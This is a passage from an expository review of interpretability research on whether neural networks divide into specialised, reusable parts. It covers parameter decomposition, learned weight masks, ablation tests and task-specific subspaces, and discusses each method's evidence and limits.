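They measured functional specialisation in three ways. In probing, they froze the network and trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one block's output. In ablation, they trained a classifier on both blocks together and then silenced one. They also measured how strongly a block's activity depended on one digit when the other stayed the same. Each measure gives a block a score for each digit, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a classifier might identify a block's own digit with 100% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Chance is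 10%, so the rescaled scores are 1 and 0.5, and the block's specialisation is the difference, 0.5. If the other block has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's overall specialisation is also 0.5.

On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. With 25 neurons per block, a Q of 0.4 means that about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the blocks are present in each direction, while a single connection each way gives a Q of 0.498. At a Q of 0.4, connections to the other block make up only a tenth of a block's volume, compared with about half for the groups in the pruned image classifiers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts connections and the other adds up their strengths, and because more weight leaves a group by chance when there are four groups instead of two.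 Still, the division in those classifiers is too weak to justify assuming that the groups have separate functions.

Factors other than structure also affected specialisation. Blocks specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then helps to guess the other. When both blocks saw both images, they specialised mainly if each had too few neurons to recognise both digits.

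### Splitting the weights themselves

Clustering puts each neuron in exactly one group, so it can't separate functions that share neurons. Parameter decomposition avoids this by writing the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which may involve many neurons and several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for the components. They must add up to the original weights (faithfulness). As few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input (minimality). Each should also span as few layers as possible and have matrices of the lowest possible rank (simplicity). A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, responds to only one direction in the incoming activity and produces output along only one direction.

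A toy network shows why this is useful. It has five inputs, few of which are on at once, and must reproduce them after passing them through a layer of two neurons. It learns to give each input its own direction in that layer, with the five directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Clustering could divide the two neurons into at most two groups, but the network has five mechanisms, one per input. The weight matrix has a column for each input, so the natural components are five matrices that each keep one column and set the rest to zero. They add up to the original matrix, and each matters only when its input is on.

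The attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues starts with a fixed number of components, each as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the highest-ranked components as its weights, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original. Other penalties keep the sum of all the components close to the original weights and keep each component simple. The method needs a lot of memory, and the user must choose in advance how many components an input should need.

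Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, which one can later combine into larger components. A small auxiliary network predicts each part's importance g for the current input, between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and penalises high values of g. Shrinking parts by random amounts is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones together. If two parts cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing one does.

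On the toy network with five inputs, and on a larger one that passes 40 inputs through ten neurons, the stochastic method recovered the columns' directions to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%. The attribution-based method had made the columns about 10% too short. The two methods disagreed about another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both found 100 components in the weights that lead into those neurons. In the weights that lead out, the attribution-based method again found about 100, while the stochastic method found a single large component that is active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a bad choice for the number of active components, but they say they had not known which answer to expect, so the true mechanisms may be unclear even in a toy network.

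### Decomposing language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the stochastic method to transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. That model was trained to predict the next token, not on final answers alone. The new version of the method searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, instead of relying on random removals alone. It found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed about 205 at each position in a text.

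Many parts had a recognisable role. One was active on forms of "to be", and another on words such as "there" and "it" that often come before them. Parts in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. Removing a single part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, so the unit responsible was a part spanning those heads rather than any one of the heads that engineers build in.

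The number of parts also seems to reflect the model and not just the method's settings, because the number in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. The parts themselves are less stable. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that when this model was decomposed from two different random starts, the directions of the best-matching parts had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical.

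The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the parts marked as important, the model predicted text no better than the original had after 12% of its training. Harmful removals found by a short search changed its predictions moderately, but those found by a search eight times as long ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that resistance to every possible removal would not be desirable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still counts the requirement to withstand removals as only partly met. Another limit is that the method tells parts apart by when the network uses them. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to have trouble with circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

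Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the part of a model's weights that it uses for chosen inputs and leave the rest as one block. In a 12-layer transformer, they looked for the parts that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two standard abbreviations in Python code. Some parts served only one of the completions. Removing the parts specific to either completion suppressed that completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged, a double dissociation. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, and the model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". The decomposition had not been trained to allow this, so the result is good evidence that the parts do what they are labelled as doing. However, both completions are memorised associations, so the experiment provides little evidence about operations that apply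 to many inputs. The method may also miss some backup mechanisms for a task, if the model has them.

Researchers disagree about whether decomposition works on larger models. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) then tried it on one weight matrix from each of three pretrained language models. A language model was shown four texts that activated a part and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by chance. For the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, which both have billions of parameters.

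Cao and colleagues' own method reached 57% to 68%. It ties each part to a feature of the model's activity and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the network's final answer. Removing the parts linked to a chosen feature changed that feature much more selectively than removing random parts did. However, the method drops the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Its parts are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think that the network itself is divided into them.

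## Do networks keep separate weights for separate sub-tasks, and reuse them?

With clustering and decomposition, researchers first find a network's parts and then work out what each part does. A researcher who already knows which sub-tasks a problem contains can instead choose a sub-task and find the weights that a trained network needs for it. Comparing these weights across sub-tasks measures how specialised they are and how much the network reuses them.

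### Learning which weights to keep

Csordás and colleagues find these weights with a learned binary mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. They train the network on the whole problem and freeze its weights. They then give each weight *i* an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

P(keep weight i) = σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Each probability starts at 0.9. While the network works through examples of one sub-task, the method repeatedly draws a random mask by computing

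sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ),

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and τ is a constant, here 1. If sᵢ exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability σ(lᵢ), the weight keeps its trained value. Otherwise it becomes zero.

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce the error on the sub-task. Rounding sᵢ to 0 or 1 would normally block the gradient, because a tiny change in lᵢ almost never changes the rounded value. The method therefore calculates the gradient as if the network had used the unrounded sᵢ, which is called the straight-through estimator. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) warns that this estimator can bias mask learning, although Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors do not build up from layer to layer.

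A penalty, α Σ lᵢ, lowers the probability of keeping any weight that the sub-task does not need. Once the mask is trained, it keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. If α is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and sub-tasks appear to share more weights than they do, but if α is too large, the mask removes necessary weights. The researchers set α by training a mask on the full problem, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

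They test both the kept subnetwork and its complement, which contains all the other weights. In a fully specialised network, the subnetwork for sub-task A does A and fails at B, while the complement does B and fails at A.

One can also compare the masks for two sub-tasks directly. If A and B are the sets of weights they keep,

- intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
- intersection over minimum (IoMin) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

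Suppose A has 100 weights, B has 400, and 80 belong to both. The IoU is 80/420, or about 0.19, which looks like little sharing. The IoMin is 80/100, or 0.8, because B contains most of A. Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, since it is usually unclear how much overlap to expect.

### Addition and multiplication

In one experiment, a dense network and a recurrent network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The intact networks did both almost perfectly.

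| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | addition mask | 100% | 0% |
| Dense | all except addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Dense | multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| Dense | all except multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |
| Recurrent | addition mask | 100% | 3% |
| Recurrent | all except addition mask | 2% | 6% |
| Recurrent | multiplication mask | 2% | 100% |
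| Recurrent | all except multiplication mask | 1% | 2% |

Each kept subnetwork could do only its own operation. With the addition mask, the dense network usually added even when the input specified multiplication. The weights outside each subnetwork did much worse on their own. Removing the addition weights from the dense network left multiplication at 69%, but removing the multiplication weights ruined addition too, so this is not a double dissociation. In the recurrent network, removing either set ruined both operations.

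The operations shared more weights in the first and last layers, where they used the same neurons, than in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The networks had therefore specialised to some extent, but neither operation had a part that could be removed without harming the other operation.

### The same operation, learned twice

To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, again keeping the last two digits. Each pair had its own input and output neurons. A dense network cannot use one adder for both pairs in a single pass, so it received one pair at a time, with the other inputs set to zero. One recurrent network received both pairs together, and another received them one after the other.

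| Network | Pair tested | Pair 1 mask | All except pair 1 mask | Pair 2 mask | All except pair 2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 100% | 20% | 1% | 92% |
| Dense | 2 | 1% | 94% | 100% | 21% |
| Recurrent, pairs together | 1 | 100% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Recurrent, pairs together | 2 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Recurrent, pairs in turn | 1 | 100% | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Recurrent, pairs in turn | 2 | 1% | 96% | 100% | 3% |

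After the researchers removed every weight in the pair 1 mask, the networks still added pair 2 correctly at least 94% of the time. Removing a shared adder would have ruined both pairs, so the networks had learned addition separately for each. The low figures are weaker evidence about reuse, because a mask for pair 1 need not include the input connections of pair 2. Without those connections, pair 2 would fail even if both pairs used the same adder.

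The method can detect sharing. In a control experiment, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so the hidden layers could not tell the pairs apart. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers.

A network may also contain more than two adders. When the researchers removed one pair's weights from the hidden layers only, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both pairs. They suggest that the network holds several subnetworks that can each add well. A mask therefore finds one set of weights that is enough for a sub-task, but there may be others.

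Another experiment tested a dense network on tasks better suited to reusing weights. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 11 versions in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so the later layers could stay the same. After each version, the researchers froze the weights it used and freed the first layer for the next. While the network had spare weights, less than 20% of the weights used for a new version came from earlier versions. Sharing rose only when the spare weights ran out or when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights. Reuse was therefore possible, but ordinary training did not favour it.

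Csordás and colleagues think the obstacle is routing, the task of bringing different data to the same weights. A shared adder must receive both pairs in the same numerical code and send its results to different outputs. In a dense network, only the weights can move data, and moving it usually changes its code. The control experiment fits this explanation, because the hidden layers could handle both pairs once the researchers had done the routing by hand. The routing problem would also explain why addition and multiplication, which used the same inputs and outputs, shared more weights than two additions with separate inputs and outputs.

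Attention solves only part of the problem. A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so it could compute a × b and c × d with one multiplier, but not a × b × c, because the second multiplication has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. Attention also moves whole lists of numbers between positions and cannot pick out arbitrary entries within a list.

### Weights for particular combinations

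If a network reuses a rule, the weights that apply it to familiar examples should also apply it to new combinations. Csordás and colleagues tested this on SCAN, a dataset in which a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". Training provides a target for each action in the output but none for the rule for "twice". The researchers first trained a recurrent network and a transformer on commands of all kinds. They then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations.

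With the mask applied, accuracy on the omitted combinations, such as "jump twice", fell sharply. If a network had one rule for "twice", the mask should have kept that rule because "walk twice" needs it, and kept the code for "jump" because the single command needs it. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to detect the patterns in which each action occurs, rather than reusable rules.

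The conclusion is plausible, but pruning could cause some of the same failures in a network that has a general rule. After pruning, the network's representation of "jump" might be good enough for that command alone but too weak for longer commands. The masked networks also did much better on the omitted combinations than networks trained only on the restricted set, so the remaining weights still held something that generalized.

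The researchers found a similar pattern with the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. They trained transformers on five kinds of problem, including sorting and differentiation, at all difficulty levels. Masks trained only on easy problems consistently lost accuracy on hard ones that follow the same rules. The size of the loss is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

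For image classification, they trained masks on photographs from nine of ten classes and tested all ten. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. However, training on nine classes also favors masks that stop the network from ever predicting the tenth, so these drops may overstate how many weights served only one class.

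### Rules made of two conditions

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for sub-tasks that a network carries out to produce a single answer. They call a network structurally compositional if it splits a task into sub-tasks and carries out each in its own subnetwork. A network could instead compare each input with stored templates for the whole task.

In one of the tasks, each picture contains two shapes, and the rule is that one shape must be inside the other and touching it. The network is given four pictures, three of which follow the rule, and must pick the one that doesn't. Two other rules combine the number of shapes with one of these conditions. The networks were ResNet50 and a wider version of it, both convolutional. A vision transformer was left out because it never learned the tasks well enough.

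A small transformer called BERT-Small received sentences instead. One rule required both the subject and the verb to be singular, so "the farmer near the parent is old" follows it but the same sentence with "are" does not. Another rule applied to a noun and a later pronoun such as "himself". Each rule also had a plural version. In the main experiments, all the networks started from random weights and learned only from the correct choice, without separate labels for the two conditions. This is final-output training, although the networks were not dense.

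Lepori and colleagues then trained a mask for each condition, using a new odd-one-out task that depended on that condition alone. Instead of drawing random masks, they used continuous sparsification. Each weight has an adjustable number sᵢ, and its mask value is σ(βsᵢ). Training minimises

error on the sub-task + λ Σ σ(βsᵢ),

while β rises to 200. When sᵢ is 0.05, for example, the mask value is about 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 200. The mask thus hardens gradually, and the final version keeps exactly the weights with positive sᵢ.

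If the network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork for "inside" should do better when the odd picture breaks only the "inside" condition than when it breaks only the "touching" condition. When that subnetwork is removed, the rest of the network should do better in the "touching" case. If the network has stored only the combined rule, the subnetwork should do equally well in both cases, and so should the rest of the network.

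The researchers tested 16 combinations of network, rule and condition, treating singular and plural versions as one rule. In all 16, the kept subnetwork did better on its own condition. Removing it had a statistically significant effect in only eight (five of the 12 for pictures and three of the four for sentences). Sometimes a network separated only one of the two conditions. In ResNet50 networks trained on number and touching, for example, "touching" had a removable subnetwork, while "number" seemed to be spread more widely.

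Pretraining BERT-Small on ordinary text made the effects of removal more consistent. In that pretraining, the network predicts hidden words, many of which depend on whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural. The improvement is therefore not evidence of what a network can learn from final answers alone. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled pictures made no clear difference.

These experiments test only for specialisation. Each network learned a single rule, so Lepori and colleagues could not test whether a network would reuse the same weights for "inside" in two different rules. Their masks also target the two conditions, not the AND that joins them. The language conditions were simple too, because the subject was always the second word and a network could check whether it was singular or plural without any grammar.

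### What a mask finds and what it creates

A mask can produce a working subnetwork even in a network that has never been trained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) deleted selected weights from untrained networks and left the rest unchanged. With the original random weights, their best simple selection rule reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, where chance is 10%. Accuracy rose to 86% when they gave all the remaining weights the same size and kept only their random signs. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that learned masks on random weights can match a trained dense network. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), a large untrained image classifier contains a subnetwork that matches the accuracy of a smaller trained one on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

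Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. Mask training searches for a selection of weights that performs the sub-task, and among millions of weights, such a selection may exist by chance. Finding a subnetwork that computes "inside" is therefore weak evidence that the original network computed it separately. A similar problem can arise when researchers match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm.

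The rest of the network is better evidence than the subnetwork itself, because mask training doesn't adjust it to perform the other sub-task. Lepori and colleagues checked this by repeating their procedure on untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks. Masks often produced subnetworks that favoured the chosen condition in these networks too, and on this measure trained and untrained networks differed significantly for only three of ten conditions, all in BERT-Small. They differed more clearly when the subnetworks were removed.

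| Network and rule | Condition removed | Selective effect in trained networks? | Different from untrained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and touching | inside | no | no |
| ResNet50, inside and touching | touching | no | no |
| ResNet50, inside and number | inside | yes | yes |
| ResNet50, inside and number | number | yes | yes |
| ResNet50, touching and number | touching | yes | yes |
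| ResNet50, touching and number | number | no | no |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | subject | yes | yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | verb | no | yes |
| BERT-Small, noun and pronoun | noun | yes | yes |
| BERT-Small, noun and pronoun | pronoun | yes | yes |

Six of the ten conditions passed both tests. In untrained ResNet50 networks, removing the subnetwork reduced accuracy on both conditions to chance. In untrained BERT-Small, removing it often reduced accuracy mainly on the wrong condition.

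The comparison still favours the trained networks somewhat. For each trained network and condition, the researchers tried 24 mask settings and picked the one whose removal had the most selective effect on validation data. They then applied the same settings to the untrained networks without searching for the best settings for those networks. The six positive results are good evidence that some trained networks use separate weights for different conditions, but they probably overstate how separate those weights are.

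In another control, Csordás and colleagues masked half of a network's layers and left the other half intact. If masking had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. It fell more when they masked the early layers of the large dense network for double addition, possibly because the mask removed parts of several redundant adders.

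If masks identify a definite part of a network, repeated masks for the same function should also agree. Pairs of masks that Csordás and colleagues trained for the same image classes had an average IoU of 0.93. In one ResNet50 network, Lepori and colleagues found agreement between 0.96 and 0.99 for "inside", depending on the layer, but only between 0.13 and 0.52 for "number". Removing either subnetwork still had a selective effect in networks trained on this rule, so a function can be separable without belonging to one fixed set of weights.

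A more recent experiment shows how much a mask can change behaviour. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained transformers to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". They trained masks on some of these test sentences and tested the masks on others.

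| Task and new position of the phrase | Full network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka interpret the high scores as evidence that the trained network already contained an algorithm for the new sentences. In translation, the masked network's score kept improving as the original network trained longer, even though the original's score hardly changed, so the mask depended on something that training had built. But the masks were trained on sentences of the new type, and this may have created an ability by combining parts that the original network never used together.

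The subnetwork did not implement a clean grammatical rule either. When the researchers erased information about phrases attached to indirect objects from its activations, it still answered many of the test sentences correctly. A rule that relied on sentence structure should have failed on all of them.

### Later evidence on reuse

Studies of transformers have since found more sharing than Csordás and colleagues did. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) applied continuous sparsification to a transformer that performs ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and repeating. Its masks act on neuron activations instead of weights, keeping some activations and replacing the rest with their average values. The researchers trained each mask to reproduce the model's own output, not the correct answer. To check the method, they built transformers from known programs, and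 it recovered every neuron the programs used.

The part for copying was the smallest, and the parts for several other operations contained most of it. The parts for repeating a string and for swapping its first and last symbols could also copy, but the copying part could do neither of those tasks. This suggests that the model uses copying within other operations.

The parts for most pairs of operations overlapped with an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The largest part kept 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.24. Smaller sets would overlap less by chance, so the figures are hard to interpret without the sizes of both parts. The parts for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were relatively poor at one another's tasks. All ten operations also read and write the same kinds of strings, and Csordás and colleagues would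 expect sharing in that case.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined the part for repeating with the part for reversing. Neither part alone could perform "echo", which writes the string and then its last symbol again, but the combination did so with 78% accuracy. However, the full model could already perform "echo", so the combination may have worked because it restored enough of that model. The set of selected neurons also changed noticeably when the researchers replaced the other neurons with zeros instead of averages.

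Results from language models are also mixed. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the attention heads that matter for two tasks, identifying a sentence's indirect object and naming the colour of an object. Five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks in GPT2-Large, but none were in the larger GPT2-XL. These models learned by next-token prediction, not from final answers alone, and their attention heads provide a form of routing that dense networks lack.

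Sharing that researchers impose is different from sharing that a network learns. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) profiles individual weights in networks trained under sparsity penalties and also combines the resulting parts after training. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) did this on a larger scale with HuBERT, a speech model pretrained to predict hidden stretches of speech. They extracted 39 subnetworks that each detect one vowel or consonant, and tried to merge them into a system that identifies both sounds in a syllable.

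Merging two subnetworks by keeping all the weights from both worked poorly, because large subnetworks dominated small ones and a weight that helped to detect one sound could interfere with detecting another. Wei and colleagues instead rescaled the masks and merged them one matrix at a time, accepting a merger only if every detector stayed almost as accurate. The merged system identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% for separate subnetworks. At least some sounds shared 99.5% of the matrices, and all sounds shared 30.3%. Much of the separation between the original masks was therefore unnecessary for the task. But the merging algorithm produced this sharing, so it is not evidence that HuBERT itself reuses the same weights for different sounds.

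## What specialised groups appear in networks that perform many tasks?

Csordás and colleagues tested reuse with two copies of one operation. A network that learns 20 tasks has many more opportunities to reuse a part, because several tasks may require remembering, comparing or reversing something. Researchers have looked for parts reused across tasks in recurrent networks trained on simple laboratory tasks and in large language models.

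### Clusters of neurons

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) builds on a 2019 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks to perform 20 tasks. The stimuli are directions on a circle, and a separate input indicates the current task. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus. In DM1 (DM for decision-making), it receives two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay, so the network must retain a direction after the stimulus has gone.

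Training compares the output with a target throughout the trial, including the wait before the response, so the network gets more guidance than it would from a single final answer. But the hidden neurons have no targets, and nothing in the training specifies which tasks share steps.

To see whether a neuron serves one task more than another, Yang and colleagues measured how much its activity varies across the stimuli within each task. If V_A and V_B are a neuron's variances in tasks A and B, its fractional task variance is

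FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B).

A neuron with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in the other task scores 0.8, so it responds mainly in task A. One with variances of 5 and 4 scores 0.11 and responds in both.

In the networks that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons formed clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks. The clusters corresponded more to steps shared by several tasks, such as reversing a direction, than to single tasks. Silencing a cluster reduced performance only on tasks that needed its step. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the same measure to 20 networks trained on choice tasks, and one of them had a shared cluster alongside specialised ones.

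Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function, the function each neuron applies to its summed input. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is never negative and has no upper limit, while tanh stays between −1 and 1. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or a similar function had over five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh, or with a version of tanh that cannot go below zero, had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed.

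In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) repeated the comparison with 11 tasks. For the Anti and DM1 tasks, 74% of the neurons in softplus networks had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in tanh networks. Both kinds of network exceeded 95% accuracy on every task, so good performance does not require specialised neurons.

### Steps that tasks share

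Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 similar tasks and studied how each network's state, the activity of all its neurons, changes over time. If the input stays constant, the state may settle at a fixed point, where it stops changing. A dynamical motif is a pattern of movement around such points that carries out one computation. For example, the networks stored directions using a ring of fixed points. When the stimulus disappeared, the state moved to a place on the ring that depended on the stimulus and stayed there until it was time to respond.

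A network trained on two tasks, responding in a remembered direction and responding in the opposite direction, used the same ring of fixed points for both. Researchers tested this by changing the task input from one task to the other in 20 small steps and locating the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly, as expected if the tasks share it. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly. A jump is weaker evidence than smooth movement, because a different path between the two inputs might have produced no jump.

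Networks that were almost ten times larger and trained without noise still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. The networks of Csordás and colleagues did not share an adder in the same way, perhaps because of the routing problem. Each pair of numbers had its own input and output neurons, whereas the tasks here use the same ones.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could build a new task from motifs it already had. They trained networks on some tasks, froze the weights, and trained only the connections from the input that identifies the new task. The new task was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks trained on just two tasks, one with a reversal and one with a memory delay, learned it about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned a reversal were much slower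 or failed.

Some networks without a reversal motif eventually developed one, even though only the new input's connections could change, so success on the new task does not prove reuse. The fixed points are better evidence, because in the prepared networks they connected smoothly with those of the earlier tasks.

Driscoll and colleagues found similar groups in tanh networks, but the groups did not align with individual neurons. They suggest that training puts computations that might interfere with each other in subspaces at right angles. If activity cannot be negative and training penalises large activations, the easiest way to do this is to give each computation its own neurons. With tanh, the subspaces can point in any direction. This may not be the whole explanation, since Yang and colleagues also found few clusters with a non-negative version of tanh.

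### Modules that single neurons hide

The information for two tasks can be separable even when both tasks use the same neurons. Suppose a network needs a number *a* for task A and a number *b* for task B, and two neurons have activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Both neurons respond in both tasks, and silencing either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the activations is *a* and half the difference is *b*, so an experimenter can erase either number and leave the other intact. The directions that carry *a* and *b* are at right angles, so rotating the axes separates them. If the activations were *a* + *b* and *b* instead, no rotation would completely separate the two numbers, but subtracting the second activation from the first would still recover *a*.

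Saha and colleagues look for such separations by multiplying a network's activity h by a matrix Q, which divides it into a part for each task and a remainder:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

They compare three families of matrices, each more flexible than the last:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs entirely to one part.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes and preserves all lengths and angles.
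- A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the activity. It must be reversible, and its condition number, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch, is kept in check.

For the recurrent networks, the researchers freeze the network and train Q together with two simple readouts. One readout must produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other must do the same for task B from z_B.

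Gradient descent cannot adjust a permutation directly, because a neuron either moves to a new position or does not. The method therefore trains a table of positive numbers, repeatedly rescaling it until every row and column adds up to 1, and then picks the nearest permutation. For an orthogonal matrix, it adjusts an unrestricted matrix M, computes B = M − Mᵀ, and sets Q = (I − B)(I + B)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. Training for the linear map starts from the fitted orthogonal matrix and penalises a large condition number.

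The test is an ablation on new trials. At every time step, the researchers apply Q, set z_A to zero, reverse the transformation and let the network continue. They then do the same with z_B. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, smaller target loss − larger side loss),

where a target loss is the fall in accuracy on the task that an ablation should impair, and a side loss is the fall on the other task.

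In one experiment, tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to judge. Average accuracy was 87.2% on each judgement. Removing the motion subspace lowered it to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The smaller target loss is 31.4 percentage points and the larger side loss is 3.6, so these averages give a DDI of about 0.28. The DDI would be about 0.37 if each removal reduced its target judgement to guessing, which is right half the time, and left the other judgement unaffected.

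| Network and tasks | Single neurons | Orthogonal subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The single-neuron scores for Anti and DM1 come from assigning neurons to tasks by their fractional task variance (FTV). Searching for a better permutation raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore had separable functions that no division of their neurons could clearly reveal. In the motion and colour experiment, both judgements require the network to add up evidence and report its direction, so the double dissociation separates two streams of data rather than two operations.

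### Could the transformation create the separation?

These networks have 256 neurons, so a linear map has 65,536 adjustable entries. With that much freedom, fitting it might produce an apparent division in any network. The same problem arises when researchers use very flexible alignment maps to match a network to an algorithm.

Testing on new trials shows that the map did not merely fit accidents in its training data. The ablation also measures the network's own answers, not those of the fitted readouts, so a subspace must affect the network's behaviour to score well, which is a much stricter requirement than containing the right information. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence. It predicted the evidence well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

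They then checked whether flexibility alone could produce a high score. In the ten motion and colour networks, fitted maps had an average DDI of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The method also did not separate tasks that share a computation. For DM1 and a version of it with a delay, the best score under any setting was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks, as expected if the two tasks use the same parts.

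These controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artefact of the maps, but they do not show that the network has exactly two parts with these boundaries. During fitting, the researchers saved several versions of each map and kept the one with the highest estimated target losses, which favours maps that impair the chosen tasks. Removing the remainder, z_rest, also lowered accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so neither subspace contains everything used for its task.

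The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. For these models, the researchers trained the maps on pairs of inputs that share one property but differ in another, such as the same scene in two artistic styles. They tested the result by finding each input's nearest neighbours within a subspace. In the image classifier Swin-Base, neighbours with the same style were 16.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and neighbours with the same content were 5.3 times as common in the content subspace. With permutations, both ratios were close to 1. Most other image models gave similar results, but the ResNet family showed little separation.

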